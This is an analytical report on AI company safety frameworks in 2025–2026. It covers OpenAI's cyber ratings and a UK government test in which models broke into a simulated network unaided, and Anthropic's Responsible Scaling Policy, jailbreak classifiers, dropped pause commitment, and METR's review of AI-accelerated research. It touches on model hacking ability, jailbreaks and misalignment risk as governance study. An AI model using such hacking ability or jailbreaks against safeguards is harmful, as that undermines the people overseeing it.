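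Rules like the 35-second limit are easier to enforce than most of the 2025 framework, because an inspector could test the limit with a stopwatch but could not measure whether a safeguard "sufficiently minimizes" a risk. Such rules are also narrower, since a model that stops promptly could still have done serious damage before anyone ordered it to stop.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the British test

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with the same rating, so the rating can't explain why it released GPT-6.2 after shelving GPT-6.1. Presumably GPT-6.2 did better on alignment. The framework provided the rating and called for safeguards, but the decision probably depended more on the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed to meet.

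The rating has unusually good outside support. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested both released models on its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both broke into the network without help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had not planted any weakness for the models to find, and GPT-6.2's median cost was only $168. The institute concluded that the results supported the Critical rating for both models.

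A company that wants to avoid expensive safeguards has a motive to rate its models too low, and the institute's results are evidence that OpenAI did not underrate its models. A high rating, however, may appeal to customers who want a powerful security tool. The institute tested the models with their safeguards turned off, on a network that nobody was defending, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. The test therefore shows how dangerous the models could be without protection, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough to justify releasing them.

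The institute published its results on 1 December, after both releases, so the results are not evidence that outside pressure drove either decision. However, OpenAI may have seen some of them earlier, because it had promised in August to let government agencies test Astra.

### Complaints from inside the company

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

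Robinson's criticism deserves weight because someone who writes safety reports is well placed to notice if decisions don't follow from the evidence in them. But it is a complaint about culture, and it doesn't identify a release that OpenAI's leaders approved against advice or a test result that they ignored. OpenAI's reply has some support, since the company had delayed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1. It doesn't fully answer the criticism, because a company can make careful decisions after a serious accident and still have the habits that allowed the accident to happen.

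An earlier dispute concerned who did the testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team at the end of July. The company denied this, but did not dispute that separate leaders now handled biological and cyber risks within existing teams. It said they all reported to Jain. The change need not weaken the framework, which gives formal duties mainly to the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders. But it could make dangers that span both areas easier to miss, such as a model that uses its hacking skill to steal biological data.

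An outsider can't settle these disputes by reading the framework or the announcements. In November OpenAI began letting researchers from four outside organisations, including METR, work on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes arrangements for talking to employees, resolving disputes and publishing results. If the assessors can see the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations as well as the models, they could find out how often OpenAI's leaders have followed the group's advice.

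## Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. This was a broader commitment than OpenAI's 2025 framework, in which OpenAI promised a halt only for models at its highest level of danger. Anthropic never paused under its promise and withdrew it in February 2026.

### What Anthropic promised

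Anthropic (2023) built its first Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs. Level 1 was for models, such as a chess program, that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Level 2 was for the models of the time, including Anthropic's own Claude 2, which sometimes gave information about weapons but too unreliably to be much use. A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

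Before training a Level 3 model, Anthropic had to make its weights very hard for criminals and terrorists to steal. It could release the model only after leading experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. If the company was not ready to meet these requirements, it would pause training or delay the release. Nobody had yet built anything at Level 4, so Anthropic left that level undefined but promised to define it before training a Level 3 model.

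Anthropic planned to test for Level 3 each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing. Anthropic aimed to design tests that would trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous. For example, if the danger began at 600 units, the warning would come at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger it, but the next test would come at 396, still well short of 600. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence, and the new version of its policy dropped the sixfold figure.

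Anthropic expected its Level 3 commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints", and committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also advertised the promise to pause. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, describes the pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The promise therefore served legitimacy from the start, whether or not the company meant to keep it.

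Anthropic's board could end the commitment by changing the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic had set up to hold itself accountable. The 2023 text also allowed a substantial loosening in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards an AI catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments. Under the policy, a catastrophic risk from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose one.

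*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that the second version, in October 2024, allowed that excuse. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. This exception was in a footnote, while the summary at the front still described a public commitment not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

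### The first real trigger

Anthropic first had to apply Level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to biological weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that Opus 4 needed these safeguards, but could not rule it out. Under the policy, a model counted as having passed a threshold unless Anthropic could show that it was safely below it. OpenAI interpreted its own rule the opposite way in its dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, treating an ability it could not measure as a reason not to apply a safeguard.

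The main new protection was a set of AI models, called classifiers, that scan users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get around a model's refusals. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks and set up a way to exempt legitimate researchers whose work the classifiers would otherwise obstruct.

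Anthropic described more than 100 security controls. Two people now had to authorise access to model weights, and the company began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them. If a model's weights took up a terabyte and data could leave at only a megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice.

The classifiers use extra computing, which Anthropic called moderate, and they sometimes block harmless questions. Anthropic expected the security standard to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, says the classifiers needed help from many departments that had other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy, but he is unsure whether it was worth all the effort.

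The tests also affected which model received the safeguards. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time and left it at Level 2 because its results had improved much less. The results for Opus 4 probably mattered less, since Anthropic had already decided to put Level 3 safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. But it made that decision because the previous model's results were approaching the threshold, so the tests did inform a decision, even though no pause followed.

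### Whether the standard or the conduct moved

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet, calling the change "a minor revision". The old standard excluded only the threat from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, which meant any employee, whatever their skill, who could get into the systems that process the weights or request temporary access to them. The standard therefore no longer covered the people best placed to steal the weights, and Anthropic did not say in the policy how many there were.

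Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees were capable of stealing the weights. That is a fair argument about likelihood, but a single theft would be enough to create that danger if the thief put the weights online.

Anthropic did a great deal of work to reach Level 3, then lowered the part of the standard that would have been hardest to meet. Unless it already satisfied the old wording, it would have needed more controls, an interim measure giving the same assurance, or a delay. Karnofsky recalls that people inside the company disagreed about whether Level 3 was supposed to stop technical staff with authorised access, and he thought that goal unrealistic in the time available. At both JPMorgan and Anthropic, the people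 subject to a limit changed it just before it would have restricted them, but only Anthropic published the new wording, with a marked-up comparison, before relying on it.

Anthropic had already dropped another promise, which concerned defining Level 4. Lovely (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company was releasing a model under Level 3 without having fully defined Level 4. The policy by then named the abilities that would call for Level 4, but it lacked the detailed warning tests promised in 2023, and Anthropic still planned to set out the safeguards in a future update. The policy's changelog records that Anthropic dropped this commitment on 31 March. On its public page about the policy's history, the company called that update "minor" and mentioned only the commitment that replaced the old one. Zhu found the same practice across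 the industry.

### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy in two parts. One part sets out what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The other sets out what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic will promote these industry-wide measures but does not promise to follow them alone.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | From version 3.0 |
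|---|---|---|
| Models that could help novices make biological weapons | Level 3 safeguards | Level 3 safeguards or better |
| Protecting weights from theft by foreign states | A requirement at higher thresholds | A recommendation to the industry |
| What happens if safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses training or withdraws the model, unless interim measures suffice | No general duty to pause |
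| Rivals' weaker safeguards | A possible reason to lower Anthropic's own | The starting assumption for its plans |
| Reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards when a model comes out | Also a risk report every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company |

Anthropic (2026) replaced the pause mainly with public disclosure. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company publicly grades itself on, such as getting its own testers to find more jailbreaks than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. The company says these goals are not hard commitments. In its risk reports, it must argue how large the remaining risks are and why the benefits justify them. If that argument depends heavily on the risks that rivals already create, the board and the Trust must approve the report in addition to the executives.

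An outsider must review a risk report only when the report covers a model that has passed the threshold for AI-accelerated research and Anthropic has removed so much from it that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewer would see the removed material and could publish disagreements. Anthropic says it is working towards reviews in other cases, and was already running trials in February.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes some promises to delay. If the company has a model past that research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation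 applies, so these promises may rarely bind. It has also kept the officer who oversees the policy, the channel for employees to report violations, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its main procedures.

Anthropic now meets California's requirements through a Frontier Compliance Framework that is separate from the policy, much as OpenAI wrote a second document for regulators. Anthropic did not give the risk of fines as a reason for dropping the pause.

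### The amendments of spring and summer

Anthropic amended the policy four times in the next five months. Version 3.1, on 2 April, clarified the research threshold and stated that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The same day, Anthropic announced that it had met two Roadmap goals by launching some security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. A company can meet such goals by starting a project or writing a report, so meeting them is weaker evidence than meeting a goal that requires a measurable result.

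Version 3.2, on 29 April, allowed the Trust to demand an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. This was the most useful amendment because it lets someone other than the executives start a review. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological weapon and refined the rules on when a single model needs its own risk analysis.

Version 3.4, on 8 July, required Anthropic to disclose where it had removed material from a public risk report. It also reduced the number of employees who see the complete text, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic openly explained the reduction, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Those who see the complete text could still notice if the public version was misleading, but other employees now have to trust them to speak up.

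### The case for giving up the pause

Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since about February 2025, three months before Anthropic first used Level 3. He argues that a company pausing alone achieves little, because others would carry on and some would welcome the opportunity. Suppose three companies each have a model that adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If the most careful company withdraws its model and its customers move to the other two, the total may stay near three points, and the industry has lost its most careful member. The argument's weakness is that all three companies can make it, and then none of them ever pauses. Anthropic answers that only governments can solve this problem.

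A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting. Karnofsky doubts that it would, because a company loses confidence that its model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous. The main evidence is Anthropic's experience with Opus 4. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of how much its models could help with biological work, but by February 2026 the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out before the work finished. A company that stopped at the first serious doubt would seem to be raising a false alarm.

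Karnofsky also thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. If staff declared that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have had to stop training, so staff were under enormous pressure to find that it had not. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself. Haddon-Cave proposed a "Risk Case" because of a similar worry.

The higher levels also required things that Anthropic did not know how to do. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which says that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. According to Karnofsky, the prospect of Level 4 left staff to choose between measures that were unlikely to work and ordinary improvements, whereas the classifiers had been a hard but achievable goal. He also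 worries that the focus on protecting weights drew effort away from less glamorous security work.

The point about distorted judgement is the most persuasive. The change removes a motive for underrating the danger, so Anthropic can be more honest in a risk report than in a decision about a threshold. Awkwardly, the motive disappears because an alarming report doesn't automatically oblige Anthropic to do anything.

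### The case against

Critics object that a promise was never binding if the company could drop it when it was close to being tested. Lovely had already asked in 2025 what a commitment means if a company can reverse it without public scrutiny. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that changes went through a defined process, including board approval. That process slows changes, but everyone in it belongs to Anthropic or to a trust that Anthropic created.

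Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and Karnofsky reports that its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. He considers an early and open revision more honest than invoking an exception at the last moment. To a critic, the same foresight shows that Anthropic kept the promise only while it demanded little. The early start is some evidence of a sincere correction, but it isn't conclusive, because a company can also foresee an inconvenient limit and remove it before it applies.

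The claim that the commitment was never binding goes too far, given what happened in 2025. Staff built the classifiers partly because the policy called for them, and a threat can change behaviour even if no one carries it out. Karnofsky attributes most of the policy's effect to a publicly declared goal that the company's leaders supported, and expects the Roadmap to have the same effect. But if busy departments acted because a halt was possible, the Roadmap will be weaker. One test is whether Anthropic meets the Roadmap's difficult goals on time when they conflict with a product launch.

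Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression that it had firmly promised to pause even if no other company did, and that the company was responsible for this. The impression benefited Anthropic, because governments, recruits and other companies admired the policy for more than two years and the company never had to pause. Even if everyone at Anthropic was sincere, outsiders have reason to trust the next promise less.

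Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They see real gains in the Roadmap and in risk reports that cover internal models, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment that Anthropic would not follow. They had never thought a pause was likely. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since admitting high risk in a report that justifies the release won't cause the outcry that breaking a promise would. They also fear that other companies will copy the retreat without adopting the new reporting.

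Their suggestions show that Anthropic had more choices than keeping the pause or replacing it mostly with reports. It could have committed to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required board approval to release any model above a certain level of ability. Neither would have forced it to stop while rivals continued, so the argument against a unilateral pause doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

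### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability. If it did so because of that ability, its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The 2025 version listed cyberattacks only as a danger to keep assessing, and version 3.0 removed even that, as Williams and Freund note. The biological thresholds call for classifiers and security, which Anthropic already applied to models on general release. The remaining promises to delay cover only models past the research threshold.

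The policy therefore doesn't seem to have required the restriction, which Anthropic had reserved the freedom to make in version 3.1. That supports Karnofsky's view that the company can hold back a valuable product without a rule that forces it to. It also means that the policy had no threshold for the danger that mattered most that month, and that the decision isn't evidence that the policy influenced Anthropic. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra raised the same difficulty.

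If Anthropic had instead restricted the model because it judged that one of the policy's conditions applied, the case would count strongly in favour of version 3.0, since the policy would have limited a major release within weeks of losing its pause commitment. The reason for the restriction matters for later models because version 3.4 still has no threshold for hacking ability, so Anthropic could give everyone access to a model equally skilled at hacking without breaking any promise in its policy.

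## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, though it had none for hacking. In August the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of safety frameworks, later read a private version of the argument for this claim. On 10 November Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold. Outsiders can therefore compare Anthropic's public statement with what it wrote for insiders and with what it then did.

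### What the threshold measures

Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July, Anthropic meets the threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" when it makes two years' worth of baseline progress in one year and the acceleration is plausibly due in substantial part to AI.

Safety work could fall behind. Suppose a safety team needs six months to study each generation of models, and a new generation used to arrive every twelve. If the pace of progress doubles, the next generation arrives just as the team finishes studying the last one. If those models then speed up research again, the team never catches up.

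Anthropic revised the threshold between its February and August risk reports, and clarified the wording in April. The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), lists the updated threshold among the changes to the policy. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", so the baseline is the pace of progress before AI assistance.

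A dispute about the February report shows why the threshold needs to measure the pace of progress. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the survey had too few respondents and one missing answer was counted as a "no". METR also objected that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it. A threshold based on the rate of progress covers that possibility. METR published its review in May, after Anthropic had clarified the threshold, so it is unclear whether the criticism influenced the wording.

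Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling the productivity of the staff. Suppose an experiment takes ten days, four to write the code and six for the training run. If AI makes the coding twice as fast, the experiment takes eight days, so the work goes only 1.25 times as fast. If AI makes the coding twelve times as fast, the experiment still takes more than six days, and the work goes less than 1.6 times as fast. The faster experiments may also be less useful.

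This is why large claims about productivity don't settle whether Anthropic has met the threshold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines another Anthropic figure, a fourfold gain. Taken literally, that figure would mean AI helped as much as making every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking, which the article considers very unlikely.

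### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic published the report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Parts of it follow the structure of a safety case. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products and systems. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

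The private version was less certain. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that it gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence therefore matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold.

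Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators, measures meant to give early notice of a change, implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nobody could measure Anthropic's acceleration to within 0.03, so an estimate of 1.97 can't show that it was below two.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers leaned against that view.

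Whether a model counts as past a threshold depends heavily on the burden of proof. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it treated a model as past a threshold unless Anthropic could show that the model was safely below. In August 2026, it treated the threshold as unmet because its best estimate, 1.97, fell just short. That estimate would have failed the 2025 test. Anthropic had less reason to guard against wrongly concluding that a threshold was unmet, because crossing one no longer obliged it to pause.

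The report's disclosures are evidence that Anthropic did not write it to reassure people. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and disclosed an unreleased model that it had no plans to sell. It also disclosed that for eleven months it had run contractors' chats without the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, which a company interested only in appearances would have left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, was won over by how much alarming information Anthropic volunteered.

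Anthropic's leaders also spoke publicly about the acceleration. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should slow down, and his first reason was that AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. Someone who read that essay would have been more worried than someone who read only the sentence in the August report.

### Measuring an acceleration close to 2

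METR also made its own estimate for October in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It started from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score for each model. An online explainer, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes how to look for acceleration by fitting one straight line to scores over time in an earlier period and another in a later period, then dividing the second slope by the first. If the best models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 1.9.

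METR did get 1.9 from the real data, but other approaches gave different results:

| Estimate of acceleration | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same analysis under other reasonable assumptions |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers |
| About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team | Overall judgement of most of METR's team, including evidence the public can't see |

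These figures can't establish whether Anthropic's true ratio was above or below 2. If we read the 95% interval as a lopsided bell curve around 1.9, the chance that the ratio exceeds 2 is roughly two in five. Even that estimate is too precise, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions about how hard the test questions are. Brinsa notes that METR found most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

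Whether the pace has doubled also depends on the baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's progress may have been slow. A gain of 16 points a year is double a baseline of 8, but not a baseline of 10. The tests are also becoming too easy, and a test on which every new model scores 98% can't be used to tell which is better.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests.

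Results from unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no change in the pace before or after it. That explanation no longer fits once the later internal models are included. Anthropic's documents had earlier given estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7. Only people with access to the company's internal results could see how far the trend had gone.

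The threshold also requires AI to have caused a substantial part of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, the average staff estimate was that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

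METR's guess shows how much the threshold's wording matters. Suppose Anthropic makes two years' progress in one, and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra year. Anthropic would meet the threshold in version 3.4, since 80% is surely a substantial part. But AI alone would have raised the pace to only 1.8 times the baseline, so Anthropic would not meet a threshold that required AI to double progress by itself.

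Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own view rather than METR's official position, compared the assessment with the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. METR's two documents of 5 November are consistent on this, because one covers the models of mid-July and the other covers the pace of research in October. Press coverage left out most of these distinctions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

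### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also learned when each unreleased model became available to most employees, so they could place it on the same timeline as the public ones. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information. METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

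METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. Anthropic kept the main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Bot Mutiny reports that the removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down.

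Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, because publishing a method that doubles the speed of AI research would spread the danger the threshold is meant to detect. But such a method would also be worth a great deal of money to a rival, so Anthropic would have wanted to hide it even if it were harmless. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the policy at Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

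An earlier review gives some support to the stated reason. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. It may have had less to cut, since the reviewers had worked only from the internal report, whereas METR's later team had seen training data and forecasts. In November Anthropic also left in METR's awkward finding that the July models might have crossed the threshold, which makes it less likely that the company used its powers mainly to suppress criticism.

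Even so, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. METR warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR can see only what the companies permit, whereas the railways that challenged the US Army engineers' forecasts did not depend on the engineers and could question them at public hearings.

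Anthropic also dropped a planned check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. If research has become twice as fast, it matters a great deal whether safety research has kept pace, and this check could have helped outsiders judge whether it had.

Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A committee with proper security could read about the bottlenecks without revealing them to OpenAI. But the committee would also need staff who could understand the evidence, and even METR's researchers found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

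### The share prospectus

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that does this in the United States must file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus describing its business and the risks to investors. Buyers can sue if the statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact it should have included. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had to consider whether investors needed to know that the company was near a threshold in its safety policy.

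Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as a plan to have AI increasingly build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it did not. On this reading, the company also told investors that it would not slow down alone but would accept outside evaluators on its premises.

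A week later, on 2 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports new wording in the risk factors, which stated that internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated that the company "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. METR's assessment came out three days later, but Anthropic would have known much of its content already because it had to read the text to decide what to remove.

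The second amendment followed on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had now met the threshold. The company based this on its overall pace and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

The day before, Anthropic had published a system card, its report on a new model's abilities and safety, for Claude Mythos 5.2. In it, the company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. But someone who read only the system card would have thought the threshold had not been met, while a reader of the prospectus would have thought it had.

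According to *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, Anthropic and some existing shareholders planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in all. On the cover, Anthropic describes its legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and states that the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic was thus using its safety arrangements to present itself to investors, in the same series of documents that contained the warning.

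### What the policy required and what Anthropic chose

Anthropic then took three expensive steps. It paused general releases of its models, delayed training by at least six weeks, and introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may be used for research. The wait gives staff time to look for faults in a model before it helps develop its successor.

The policy did not clearly require any of them. It no longer contains a general duty to pause, and its remaining promises to delay depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors. One of those promises requires clear evidence that nobody will catch up soon. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers might suggest that Anthropic is accelerating faster than the others, but it falls far short of that standard.

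The policy does require outside review when a model has crossed the threshold and Anthropic redacts its risk report too heavily. But Anthropic based its determination on expected models and its overall progress, and maintained that its newest model had probably not crossed the threshold. Read strictly, the policy may not require review until Anthropic says that a particular model has crossed it. METR's review of the August report is therefore better evidence that Anthropic was willing to allow outside review than that the threshold required it.

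Amodei's essay of 30 November presents the company's measures as voluntary steps towards the legislation he wants. In December, Anthropic's website still described the policy as a "voluntary framework". The law adds little to this framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains nothing binding on how it uses models internally, which is where AI research happens. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility, and pointed to decisions that had cost it money, including the delay to Mythos.

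The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei thinks the law should impose, which is perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. Anthropic may be unwilling to wait that long while its rivals don't, which is the argument it gave for dropping its commitment to pause. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls the essay a step in the right direction. But he thinks even the proposed legislation falls short, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Six weeks could be enough to finish some tests, but hardly enough to reduce the risk that far.

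### A working alarm or a legal disclosure

On the more favourable reading, the threshold worked as an early warning should. Anthropic wrote it down before knowing the result and did not change the wording as the estimates approached 2. JPMorgan, by contrast, replaced its risk model when the old one would have forced its traders to sell. Anthropic also declared the threshold met on the basis of future models, without waiting for a current model to clearly cross it. Within three weeks it had delayed training and paused releases, even though it had strong financial reasons to keep releasing models. It had told investors of about $895 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

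The dates also fit a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic disclosed to protect itself legally. The private August report had already called it plausible that Anthropic exceeded a factor of 2, yet the company first warned publicly that it might be about to meet the threshold only once it was selling shares. It changed "may imminently meet" to "have met" eight days later, five days after METR published evidence that Anthropic might already have passed the threshold. By then, a cautious lawyer would have advised disclosure. If Anthropic had sold the shares without mentioning the threshold and research had then sped up dangerously, investors could have shown a court the August report.

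The disclosure warned of a catastrophe, but it could also have helped the share sale, because investors may be pleased to learn that an AI company's research has doubled in speed. The determination is therefore a poor test of Anthropic's candour. An announcement in August that the company might have crossed the threshold would have been a better test, because METR had only just begun its assessment and Anthropic would not file its prospectus for more than two months.

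Securities law probably explains the timing and wording of the determination better than the policy does, but it doesn't explain the delays. A company has to describe a risk in its prospectus but doesn't have to stop a training run, so Anthropic could have met its legal duties with a paragraph. The delays are therefore stronger evidence than the determination that its leaders took the acceleration seriously. It is less clear whether the threshold caused the delays, because Amodei had been arguing for a slowdown since September and might have ordered them even if the policy had never mentioned research.

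The published threshold of 2 most clearly affected what Anthropic had to say. METR could ask whether 1.97 was really below the threshold, and Anthropic's lawyers had to decide what to tell investors about the answer. If there had been no threshold, METR could have reported that research was speeding up, and Anthropic could have agreed without committing itself to anything.

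## What the cases have in common and where they differ

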